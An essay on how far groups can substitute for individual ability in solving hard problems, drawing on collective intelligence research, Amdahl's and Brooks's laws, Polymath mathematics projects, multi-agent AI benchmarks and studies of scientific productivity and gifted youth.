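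Other researchers have questioned whether c exists. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six samples totalling 487 groups and concluded that the data did not support a general factor that explains much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced c in every attempt, while every attempt by independent researchers had failed at least in part.

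On the other side, Riedl and colleagues (2021), a team that includes Woolley, combined 22 of their own studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.27, and c accounted for 44% of the variation. This is by far the largest body of data, but Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that it includes only studies that used the team's own online tests and leaves out most of the studies with conflicting results.

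The meta-analyses in *g versus c* compared the two kinds of intelligence as predictors of how groups did on a later task:

| Predictor | Groups | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective intelligence factor | 857 | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Members' average IQ | 366 | 0.06 | −0.08 to 0.20 |

These results seem to favour Woolley, but the IQ figure comes from only five samples. Three earlier meta-analyses of group performance in general had put the correlation with members' average intelligence at 0.28, about as high as the figure for c. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

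Rowe, Hattie and Munro then ran their own study with 85 students in 29 groups. Two factors described the groups' scores better than one. The first covered matrix puzzles, brainstorming and memory, and the second covered vocabulary. This split roughly matches a standard distinction between reasoning about new problems and using acquired knowledge. The two-factor model still fitted the data rather poorly, and 29 groups are too few for the result to be more than suggestive. The groups' scores were not significantly related to how evenly members shared the conversation, the share of women, or members' skill at reading emotions.

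Their most relevant result concerns matrix puzzles, which ask for the missing piece of a pattern. A group's score on these correlated at 0.69 with both its members' average score on an individual intelligence test and its best member's score. The group's total score on all five tests correlated at only 0.24 with its members' average intelligence. Rowe, Hattie and Munro argue that individual ability looks unimportant when the group's tasks have little in common with the test its members took alone. Some tasks in the collective intelligence tests require little hard reasoning. In *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, Woolley describes one in which members retype a text into a shared document as fast as possible.

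That explanation can't be complete. In Woolley's first study, her team also measured individual intelligence with matrix puzzles and gave the groups other matrix puzzles. A group's score correlated only 0.19 with its members' average score and 0.33 with its best member's score. All these figures are imprecise because the first study had only 40 groups and the later one had 29. The true correlation with the best member's score could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.58 in the first study and from 0.43 to 0.84 in the later one.

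Assigning people to groups at random also hides some of the effect of ability on group performance. The standard deviation of IQ falls from 15 among individuals to about 9 among the averages of random trios, because clever and less clever members partly offset each other. Most groups in a study therefore have similar average IQs, and small differences in how well they cooperate can affect their results more than the differences in IQ do. Even if average IQ correlates only weakly with performance among such groups, three outstanding mathematicians could still do better than three randomly chosen people.

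### How far members' ability limits a group

The experiments on reasoning suggest that a group is limited, though not strictly, by its best member. Groups regularly beat their average member, often come close to the best of an equal number of people working separately, and on a few tasks do modestly better than that person. They do so mainly where someone can demonstrate a right answer and members can catch one another's slips. Shaw's result on the missionaries puzzle is the only one here that hints at a group solving what its members could not, and her results on the last two problems show that discussion doesn't guarantee this.

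The research on collective intelligence doesn't overturn this. Even if c is real, it describes how groups compare with each other on a mixed set of tasks. Woolley's team didn't test whether a well-organised group of weak solvers can solve a problem that only a strong solver can solve alone. To test this, researchers would have to test people individually on problems of rising difficulty, form groups whose members all fail above a certain level, and then give those groups problems above that level.

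Nearly all the evidence comes from short puzzles and exercises done by students or online volunteers. A typical set of collective intelligence tests takes at most one or two hours. In *Better together*, which also used room assignments, participants rated the mental load of the more complex task at only about 5 out of 9. Most of the groups were people who had just met, and Wiley and Jensen deliberately left out groups of friends. Established teams may lose less to poor coordination. AI Impacts cites a 2015 experiment on detecting deception in which groups that had worked together before outperformed new ones.

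Members of research teams also have months or years to teach one another, and someone who couldn't contribute on the first day may be able to after a year. An hour-long laboratory session hardly allows for this, so the experiments probably underestimate what a group can eventually do. But the puzzles could be explained in a few minutes. If a question takes years of training just to understand, a group of beginners would be much further from the answer than any group in these experiments.

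## Dividing a problem among many workers

The puzzles in these experiments were small enough for one person to hold in mind. Other problems are too large for one person to finish in a lifetime. A group can still solve such a problem by splitting it into parts, working on them separately and combining the results.

Splitting a problem can achieve much more than repeated attempts at the whole. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas, or intermediate results, and ten mathematicians each have an even chance of proving any one of them, independently of the rest. A single mathematician has a 0.5¹⁰ chance, or about 0.1%, of proving all ten. If the ten work apart and only a complete proof counts, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them succeeds. If they pool their lemmas, there is a 99.9% chance that somebody proves any given lemma, and the group has about a 99% chance of completing the proof.

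The example assumes that the lemmas can be proved separately, that people can check each one, and that somebody has already worked out which lemmas are needed. Without checks, a single faulty lemma ruins the proof. Finding the right lemmas can also be harder than proving them, so the group may need one very able person to find them before the others can start.

The difficulty must also be spread across the parts. If nine of the lemmas are easy and each mathematician has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving the tenth, the group's chance is about 1% whether or not it splits the work.

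### Work that has to wait

Some steps can't start until others are finished. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how much this limits a machine with many processors, and the same arithmetic applies to people. Let s be the share of a job that workers must do in sequence, and suppose that N workers can divide the rest perfectly. If one worker needs one unit of time for the whole job, N workers need s for the sequential part and (1 − s)/N for the rest, so

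speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

With s = 0.1, no number of workers can finish more than ten times as fast as one.

| Share done in sequence | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A faster worker faces no such limit, because she also does the sequential steps faster. With s = 0.1, matching someone five times as fast takes 9 ordinary workers, and matching someone nine times as fast takes 81. No number of them can match someone ten times as fast. With s = 0.2, no number can match even someone five times as fast. The number of ordinary workers needed to match a faster one therefore depends on how much of the job is sequential. If harder problems have a larger sequential share, isotropy fails even when every worker can do every part.

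Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. Suppose it takes ten days to plan a survey and one day to survey each district. Planning is 10% of the work with 90 districts but only 1% with 990. So extra people are often more useful for taking on a bigger job than for finishing the same job sooner.

A lot of the work in research may have to wait for earlier work to finish. Yudkowsky argues that the main difference between the 11th century and the 21st is time, in the sense of room for events to happen one after another, which he calls "serial causal depth". Inventors couldn't develop jet planes at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and nobody could invent the transistor until others had discovered electricity and passed the knowledge on. The serial depth of a task is the number of steps that people have to take one after another.

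Part of his evidence is that the chip manufacturer Intel did not double its research staff to bring out new generations of chips twice as fast, although he thinks it could have found the money with some difficulty. He infers that Intel expected most of its future returns to come from discoveries that would build on its current ones. This is plausible, but it is also possible that doubling the staff would have made the work 50% faster and still not have been worth the cost. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel may also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

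Some impressive tasks take few serial steps. Yudkowsky cites a rule from neuroscience that anything a brain does in one second takes at most about a hundred steps in a row, because neurons can't fire faster than that. He uses the rule to show what brains can't do. But people recognise a face in less than a second, so billions of neurons working in parallel can do that in at most about a hundred steps.

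In some fields, neither more minds nor faster ones would help much. He remarks that if all astronomers thought twice as fast, they would still have to wait for telescope time.

### The cost of coordination

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers need training from people who are already busy, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Amdahl's formula leaves out this extra work. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs who might need to communicate, so 5 people form 10 pairs and 50 people form 1,225.

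Suppose a job would take one person 1,000 hours, 100 of which must be done in sequence, and every worker has to spend an hour with every other worker. Ten workers would finish in 199 hours and thirty in 159, but a hundred would take 208. A thousand would take about 1,100 hours, which is longer than one person would need.

Groups avoid most of these meetings by having everyone report to a coordinator, which takes only N − 1 links. But the coordinator has to understand how all the parts fit together, and the others may have to wait for decisions.

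Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for evidence of Brooks's law in teams of 1 to 32 AI agents, which are language models that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. The teams worked on eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library management system. Token use per agent (tokens are the word fragments a model reads or writes) was lowest at around eight agents, while total token use kept rising as teams grew. This is weak evidence for Brooks's law. Token use per agent can fall at first simply because more agents share the same fixed work, and it doesn't show whether the larger teams finished sooner or wrote better software.

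### Gaps between primes

In one well-documented case from mathematics, some steps could be split among many workers and others could not. The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Before 2013, nobody had proved, without assuming some other conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. That year Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved it for a distance of 70 million. He combined and modified methods that several other number theorists had developed, and noted that his bound could be improved.

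Within weeks, other mathematicians were lowering the bound, and soon organised themselves as a Polymath project. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had invented this format, in which many people make small contributions to one problem in a public online forum. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) gathers the participants' recollections.

| When | Bound | What lowered it |
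|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 70,000,000 | Zhang's proof |
| A few weeks later | 59,470,640 | Small adjustments by several people |
| End of June 2013 | below 7,000 | The Polymath project |
| Later in 2013 | 4,680 | The Polymath project |
| Late October 2013 | 600 | A new method by James Maynard |
| May 2014 | 246 | The Polymath project together with Maynard |

The work that lowered the bound to 4,680 could be divided because of how Zhang's proof is built. The proof uses patterns such as (0, 2, 6). If we add the same number n to each member, nothing prevents n, n + 2 and n + 6 from all being prime. The pattern (0, 2, 4) is not permitted, because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3. Zhang showed that for any permitted pattern with 3.5 million members, at least two of the resulting numbers are prime for infinitely many n. The gap between those two primes is at most the width of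 the pattern. So people could lower the bound by finding narrower patterns or by proving the theorem for patterns with fewer members.

Terence Tao, who helped lead the project, recalled that it split into five groups. Two groups improved estimates of how the primes are distributed, and a third combined these estimates. A fourth used the result to calculate how many members a pattern needed, and the fifth looked for the narrowest pattern of that length. Tao compared this to a factory production line. The steps came in a fixed order, but the groups could work at the same time because each could start from the latest figures of the group before it, and they needed to pass on very little. The resulting paper was 163 pages long, but no participant had to absorb all of it during the research.

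Maynard made his contribution outside this division of labour. He had avoided working too close to the project so as not to compete with it. While going back over ideas from several months earlier, he saw how to get past the obstacles that had stopped him. His method didn't need the new estimates of how primes are distributed, which were the most difficult part of both Zhang's work and the project's. Improving every part of the old proof would not have led to this method, because the method left some of those parts out.

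Tao found the same modification independently, and *Bounded gaps between primes* (Green, 2014) credits both men with the simpler proof, so it would be wrong to conclude that a lone genius beat the crowd. The crowd also had only one or two dozen active members, several of them leading experts.

The group also had new ideas. In the second phase, which started from Maynard's method, the participants wanted to improve a related bound that assumes an unproved conjecture. To do so, they had to raise a certain measure of efficiency above 2. Small improvements took it from 1.845 to 1.937 and then to 1.951. After several weeks, they found a new trick that raised it to 2.018.

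Maynard said the project ran smoothly partly because its goals were clearly defined and the problem was modular. Other Polymath projects had less favourable problems, and some stalled when their first ideas ran into obstacles, even though they began with just as many enthusiastic participants. The first project, however, found a new proof of an important theorem within about six weeks.

### Twenty-two million questions

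A later project started with a problem that was already a list of separate questions. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) studied simple algebraic laws about an operation that combines two things into one, such as the commutative law, under which the order of the two things doesn't matter. There are 4,694 such laws that use the operation at most four times. The participants wanted to know, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether the first implies the second. That makes 22,028,942 questions (4,694 × 4,693).

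More than fifty people contributed, many of whom had never met and some of whom had no graduate training in mathematics. In a traditional collaboration, a few colleagues check one another's work, but there was too much material here to check by hand. Contributors therefore had to submit their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify them. Computer verification mattered because many of the informal proofs contained errors.

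The project took less work than the number of questions suggests, because one answer often settles many others. If law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Of the roughly 8.2 million true implications, only 10,657 needed a direct proof. Automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs, found a complete set of these proofs very quickly. Simple counterexamples refuted most of the false implications.

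The project began in September 2024, and by 16 October only 362 questions remained, less than 0.002% of the total. Resolving those took another six months. About two dozen of the false implications required delicate custom constructions, and the hardest alone took several months. For a variant of the problem that allows only finite collections, one question was still open in December 2025 despite extensive efforts.

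The crowd was thus extremely efficient on nearly all the questions and slow on the hardest ones. Its size still helped somewhat with those. People could test methods on easier questions before applying them to the remaining ones, and a participant who joined later brought a useful theory that the first members hadn't known. Several people also worked together to write the hardest proof in Lean, which took just over 4,000 lines.

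The organisers had chosen a problem that suited a large group. Bolan and colleagues point out that mathematicians more often face a few extremely hard problems, where it is difficult to turn incomplete progress into clean partial results. The project shows what a large group can do once somebody has found a good way to divide the problem, but it doesn't show how often hard problems can be divided that well.

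### Researchers who do not stack

In some fields nobody agrees on how to divide the problem. Nate Soares works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He claims that researchers in his field don't "stack", meaning that making a team of highly skilled researchers four times as large wouldn't cut the time they need to about a quarter. In his experience, each newcomer who can lead research pursues a new direction. Assistants and support staff might make such a leader about twice as fast, but adding a second leader hardly speeds up the first. Soares has tried several ways to get leaders to work in the same direction, without success.

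His explanation is that there are very many possible directions, and the few people with promising intuitions have very different ones. In his deliberately crude model, every leader's approach would succeed after 30 years of work, so adding leaders doesn't shorten the wait. He grants that real approaches take different lengths of time, so extra people help at least a little.

The benefit of adding leaders depends on how those times vary. If each approach is equally likely to take any time from 10 to 50 years, the average wait for the first success is 30 years with one leader and 18 with four, and no number of leaders can bring it below 10. If instead each approach has the same small chance of succeeding every year, however long its leader has already worked on it, the average wait falls in proportion to the number of leaders, even if they never cooperate. If one leader would take 30 years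 on average, the first of four would succeed in about 7.5. Soares's conclusion therefore requires that every workable approach takes a long time, which he hasn't shown.

Many approaches may also never succeed. If each has a 10% chance of working at all, ten leaders trying different approaches have a 65% chance that at least one will work, even if they don't reach a solution any sooner.

Soares bases his claim on his own observation of a few people, and leaders may have reasons other than intuition to start their own programmes, such as prestige. The history of prime gaps also suggests that researchers who can't combine their efforts at first may be able to later. Number theorists couldn't divide up the work of improving the bound until Zhang proved the first one. Within weeks of his proof's publication, a dozen or more people were improving parts of it. Soares thinks that fields often develop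 this way, with later researchers following whoever found something good. If so, extra people in a young field mainly raise the chance that somebody finds the first result worth dividing up.

### Teams of AI agents

AI agents allow a more controlled test, since researchers can give the same task to one agent or to a team of copies. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) tested nine models on six sets of tasks, with each model working alone and in four kinds of team, some with a coordinator and some without. For each set, the table compares the average success of single agents with that of the best kind of team. Choosing the best kind slightly favors the teams.

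| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Work on a computer's command line | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

The researchers' records of the runs explain the two extremes. A single agent analysing a merger looked through news and company filings one after another and didn't get far with any of them. In a team, one agent took the news and regulation, another the filings and a third the effects on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, making a certain wall takes three moves: look up the recipe, place the blocks and craft the wall. One team had one agent look up the recipe, another check which blocks were available, though every agent could already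 see this, and a third craft the wall.

Under Amdahl's law, extra workers are at worst useless on a sequential task. Here they made performance worse, because the teams used much of their limited budget on messages. The number of turns a team took grew roughly as the number of agents raised to the power 1.72, somewhat more slowly than Brooks's count of links.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. They had only six sets of tasks, and after allowing for this in their statistics, they treated the link between single-agent success and the effect of adding agents as a tendency, not an established result. It might still suggest that adding agents is more useful on harder problems. However, financial analysis and Minecraft planning scored almost the same on their complexity index, and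 teams helped on one and hurt on the other. Whether a task could be split into separate parts seems to have mattered more than how hard it was.

On the web tasks, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers in all three model families, so deciding how to divide the work was evidently not the hardest part of those tasks.

### Teamwork or extra computation

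A team of agents usually does more computing than one agent, so dividing the work may explain little of its success. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team in which Claude Opus 4 directed several copies of the less powerful Claude Sonnet 4. On the company's own test of research questions, the team did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. For instance, it found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by giving different searches to different agents. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

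But such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents use about 4 times as many. On a public test of finding obscure information, token use alone accounted for 80% of the differences in performance. The engineers concluded that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. They also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

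The lead agent could also divide the work badly. When it gave vague instructions about a computer chip shortage, one agent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic considered teams poorly suited to tasks with many dependencies between the parts, which in its view included most programming at the time.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents and teams given the same number of tokens for thinking, to isolate the effect of teamwork. The questions required chaining several facts, such as identifying a film's director and then the director's birthplace. With 500 tokens, single agents answered 39.0% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 38.0% for the best kind of team. Teams did better only with 100 tokens, too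 few for either to reason usefully. At every larger budget, the single agent did best or statistically tied for best.

They explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent has in view, and M a message that an agent writes on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can lose information about the answer but can't add any. So an agent that makes perfect use of everything in view can't gain by dividing the work. Real models make poor use of long or confusing material, and people forget things, which is why splitting a large problem can still help. When Tran and Kiela allow for this in their theory, teams can catch up with the single agent or overtake it.

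Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies of agent teams. A team had beaten a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and combine its answers, usually by a vote. On average, teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single models that had several attempts or similar resources. Most of the nine studies were already sceptical of agent teams, so this average doesn't describe the research as a whole.

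Many of the studies also gave every agent the same question, which tests discussion more than division of labour. The financial tasks in Kim and colleagues' study are better evidence that division itself can help, because the researchers tried to give teams and single agents equal resources. But the teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts the study as having matched only the maximum number of iterations, so some of the large gain in finance may be due to extra computation.

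In his own experiment, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence as well. Five copies of a small model had to choose among four candidates. Each copy saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate and two of the six facts that favoured the right one. After discussion, the copies chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A single copy that saw all the facts was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. All five copies mentioned both of their facts favouring the right candidate in only 6% of cases. Stronger models may well be better at sharing what they know, but a group that divides a problem always has to recombine the parts.

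## How steeply results rise with individual ability

When a group can't divide a problem well, a more capable person may be more useful than several extra members. The size of this advantage depends on how steeply results rise with ability. If they rise steeply, a small difference in ability between two researchers leads to a large difference in what they discover. Researchers' output is very unequal, but it is hard to tell how much of the inequality comes from ability.

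### The unequal output of scientists

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted how often each author appeared in an index of chemistry papers. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016) explains that he covered only surnames beginning with A or B and credited joint papers to the senior author alone. About 60% of authors had a single paper. Authors with n papers were 1/n² as common as those with one, so a quarter as many had two papers. Lotka also used a list of outstanding contributions to physics to account for quality as well as quantity.

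Studies with more data often find that a lognormal curve fits better, meaning that the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. *Publish or perish*, which covers more than three million authors, reports this fit and warns that people can mistake a lognormal curve for a power law like Lotka's. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) estimates researchers' productivity rather than just their output, and finds differences of roughly a factor of ten.

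Lotka's count leaves out everyone who published nothing. In a typical case described by Zener (1968), more than a third of a research staff published no papers in four years, and a very small fraction of the staff wrote a large share of the papers.

### Many modest advantages

The physicist William Shockley proposed an explanation in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). To publish a paper, a researcher has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with revisions. If she fails at any of these eight steps, there is no paper, so her rate of publication is proportional to the product of her chances of succeeding at each.

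Suppose a project must clear eight hurdles to become a paper, and an average researcher clears each one half the time. Then 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, of her projects become papers. A researcher who is 50% better at each hurdle clears it 75% of the time, so 0.75⁸, or 10%, of her projects become papers, about 26 times as many.

The model also explains the lognormal curve. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. Most people at the top of the lognormal curve don't need to be good at everything. Suppose the eight abilities vary independently along bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and one standard deviation makes a person 50% better at a hurdle. Only about one person in 2.5 million is then at least 50% better than the median at all eight hurdles, which is enough to produce about 26 times the median output.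 But about one in 430 produces at least that much, usually through a mixture of larger and smaller strengths.

A single weakness can cancel most of a researcher's other strengths. A researcher who clears seven hurdles 75% of the time and the last only 5% of the time turns 0.7% of her projects into papers, which is not much better than average. But readers of *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an ecologist's blog post, pointed out that a colleague can help with that hurdle. Suppose one researcher is strong at four of the eight hurdles, another is strong at the other four, and each is average at the rest. Alone, each turns 2% of her projects into papers. If each takes the hurdles she is good at, they turn 10% of their joint projects into papers, the same share as someone who is strong at all eight.

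If these researchers work alone and all papers count equally, 26 average ones publish as much as the able one. If we combine Shockley's model with the logistic model of ability, that number rises with difficulty. Someone who clears a hurdle 75% of the time has three times the odds of someone who clears it 50% of the time. In the logistic model, that ratio stays the same as the hurdles get harder, so when the average researcher clears each one only 25% of the time, the abler one clears it 50% of the time. She is now twice as likely to clear each hurdle, up from 1.5 times, and matching her over eight hurdles takes 2⁸, or 256, average researchers. On even harder projects the number can rise toward 3⁸, or 6,561. So the number of average researchers needed to match an abler one levels off quickly when a problem has a single step, but can keep rising much longer when it has several.

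It's difficult to check how many factors there are. Zener developed a method for working this out from the exact shape of the distribution of output, but the answer depends on how we assume each factor varies.

### Problems that have defeated others

In theoretical fields, the value of a person's work also depends on how able everyone else is. When people carry water to a fire, a weak person's bucket still helps, and someone twice as strong carries about twice as much. But a mathematician who solves a problem that others have already solved usually adds little. Most open problems are ones that able people have tried and failed to solve. Someone slightly more able than those people may solve many of them, while someone slightly less able may contribute almost nothing.

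Suppose there is one problem at each difficulty level from 1 to 200, and everyone can solve exactly the problems up to their own level. If earlier researchers have solved everything up to level 120, a newcomer can solve one open problem for each level they are above 120. Someone at 119 can solve none, someone at 121 can solve one, and someone at 130 can solve ten.

The argument works only if there is a sharp ceiling, as in this example, or if performance follows a normal curve. Under the logistic curve, a slightly better solver's advantage soon stops growing, no matter how hard the remaining problems are.

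The argument also treats ability as a single number, but a problem may remain open because the methods people have tried don't work on it, rather than because nobody who tried was able enough. Richard Feynman was an exceptional physicist, but he credited his reputation for doing integrals to a technique that he had learned from a book and his colleagues didn't use. They brought him the integrals that their own methods had failed to solve.

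### How wide the human range is

The gaps in talent may be large enough to explain the gaps in results without a steep gradient. In *Genes can't explain genius*, Bessis compares mathematics with sprinting. When Usain Bolt set his 100-metre world record, he was only about 3% faster than the runner who came last. By contrast, Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, thinks Terence Tao is at least ten times as fast as he is at making sense of new mathematical concepts. This is one person's impression, but Bessis, also a mathematician, says most of the career mathematicians he knows see similar gaps.

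But sprint finalists are a highly selected group. AI Impacts notes that the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. It also reports that some people have to work ten times as hard as others to pass their high school classes. But in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), the psychologist David Wechsler compared people near the top and bottom of the range on abilities and bodily traits that have a natural unit, and found that the higher value was seldom more than about three times the lower one. Both findings could be right, because modest ranges in several simple abilities can multiply into a wide range in a complex one.

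For the same reason, people who think ability varies little but results rise steeply with it may not really disagree with people who think ability varies a lot but results rise gently. Suppose one student learns a proof ten times as fast as another. Ability has no natural unit, so we can call this a small gap in ability with a large effect, or a large gap in ability. We would predict the same results either way.

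We also can't use the range of ability among people to work out how hard it would be to improve the best minds. AI Impacts points out that breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but this doesn't mean that adding a random part would make it better. Some of the variation between people may similarly come from harmful mutations, so people could differ greatly in ability even if building a better mind is very difficult.

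### Can genes explain extreme talent?

Bessis argues that the enormous gaps in talent are too large for genes to be their main cause. Complex human traits depend on many genes, each with a tiny effect. If these effects add up, the trait follows a bell curve, as height does. Bell curves don't produce people who exceed the average many times over. Even Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was about 60% above average height. Bessis suspects the main cause is a feedback process in which early success leads to further success.

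One of Bessis's readers objected that mathematical talent may require several abilities, each of which follows a bell curve and is partly inherited, but which combine non-linearly. Shockley's model has the same structure. Bessis replies that only an extremely non-linear mechanism could produce such large gaps in talent, and that it would add so much random variation that genes would no longer explain much.

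When effects multiply, gaps in ability can be large even though genes account for most of the variation. Suppose a trait follows a bell curve, genes account for 80% of its variation, and each standard deviation doubles the speed at which a person learns mathematics. Someone four standard deviations above average then learns 16 times as fast as someone at the average, and genes account for about 76% of the variation in speed. Large gaps in talent are therefore compatible with a mostly genetic cause, but they aren't evidence for one.

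Bessis also cites his own career as evidence. He struggled as a doctoral student but later proved a conjecture older than himself, and he credits the change partly to rebuilding his confidence. We can't tell from one career how common such changes are. Whether an exceptional mathematician's ability comes from genes or practice doesn't affect how many average mathematicians it would take to replace her. But if practice and confidence matter a great deal, it should be easier to produce more people like her.

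### Equal researchers with unequal records

The feedback Bessis describes can also produce unequal output among people of equal ability. A scientist with a well-known paper gets more grants, better students and more attention for her next paper. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect, and others call it cumulative advantage.

Suppose a fixed group of equally able scientists each start with one paper, and every new paper goes to one of them with probability proportional to the number that scientist already has. After a long time, one scientist in a hundred has at least 6.6 times as many papers as the median, and one in a thousand has at least ten times as many. All the inequality comes from luck and feedback. Bessis says this process leads to a Pareto distribution, which is even more unequal, but a Pareto distribution requires new people to keep joining. A fixed group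 produces an exponential distribution.

Luck can make scientists' records unequal even without feedback. If twelve equally good scientists each try a different approach and only one approach works, just one of them will make the discovery.

Researchers have tried to identify the cause from the shape of the distribution. *Zipf's law and log-normal distributions in measures of scientific output across fields* (2010), a study of Slovenian research, found that citations of individual papers followed a power law, but the records of individual researchers were usually lognormal. It concluded that feedback contributes to a researcher's record but can't be its main cause. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) also found a lognormal distribution, but described it as consistent with cumulative advantage. Multiplying abilities and multiplying opportunities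 can produce the same curve, so skewed output alone can't prove that ability is skewed. To tell the two apart, we need a measure of ability taken before people's careers began.

### Differences within the top one per cent

The threshold hypothesis holds that, above a certain level, more intelligence does not improve results. If this is right, a genius's extra intelligence gives no advantage over someone who is merely very clever.

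The main evidence against it comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971 and has followed more than 5,000 talented people. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains that most of them were selected using the SAT, which they took in seventh grade, at about age 12. The SAT was designed for students finishing high school. A test made for 12-year-olds would have been too easy to separate the very able from the exceptionally able.

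*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports on a study of more than 2,300 people in the top 1% of ability. Lubinski and Benbow, who direct the study, divided the participants into quarters by their scores at age 13 and compared their achievements more than 25 years later. RIOT IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence* gives the figures for the top and bottom quarters, citing an earlier article by Lubinski.

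| Achievement | Odds in the top quarter relative to the bottom quarter |
|---|---|
| Income in the top 5% | 2.31 |
| Patent | 3.01 |
| Doctorate | 3.56 |
| Literary or scholarly publication | 4.55 to 4.97 |

These are ratios of odds, so RIOT IQ is wrong to say that people in the top quarter are 3.56 times more likely to earn a doctorate. If 20% of the bottom quarter earned one, for example, an odds ratio of 3.56 would mean that 47% of the top quarter did, which is about 2.4 times the share. The odds ratio is much closer to the ratio of probabilities when an achievement is rare.

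Differences in education don't fully explain the link between ability and results. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* followed 1,586 people from the top 1% of ability. Among those with bachelor's degrees, and likewise among those with master's degrees and doctorates, people with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or scientific publication as adults. Lubinski and Benbow say similar results hold after allowing for the quality of the university.

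Children with very high scores may also have had better teachers or more ambitious parents, and a high score can itself lead to opportunities. Lubinski and Benbow believe that special educational programmes improve the chances of an outstanding career, so part of the apparent effect of ability could come from the opportunities these children received. Talent searches also attract volunteers, although *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that random samples of gifted people show the same pattern.

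Even exceptional scores did not determine what people went on to achieve. Lubinski and Benbow give results for two groups who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for their age in mathematical or verbal reasoning. In the first group, of 320 people, 44% earned doctorates, 24% had a peer-reviewed publication and 15% had a patent. In the second, of 259 people, the figures were 37%, 39% and 9%. These rates are remarkable, since fewer than 2% of Americans earn a doctorate and about 1% hold a patent. But most people in each group had neither a publication nor a patent.

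People in the top 1% are not interchangeable, because the kind of ability they had mattered too. Among 563 participants who also took tests of spatial ability, those who later secured patents tended to be stronger spatially than verbally, while those who published in the humanities or social sciences tended to be stronger verbally. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* summarises the research as showing that people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, and their pattern of abilities predicts the field.

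### From the Olympiad to research

Mathematics offers a more direct test, because the International Mathematical Olympiad measures how well teenagers solve hard problems. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule's *Invisible Geniuses* (2020) traced the careers of 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11.

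Compared with others from the same country and year, contestants with one more point were 1 percentage point more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics. They also had about 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. These gains multiply, so a lead of one standard deviation corresponds to about a third more publications and 60% more citations. (The percentages are approximate, because most contestants never published any mathematics and the analysis had to add one to everybody's count before taking logarithms.)

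The differences were larger for outstanding achievements. Among people with doctorates in mathematics, Olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten best departments. This figure is based on very few people, since only 145 gold medallists had mathematics doctorates and fewer than ten of all the contestants won a Fields Medal.

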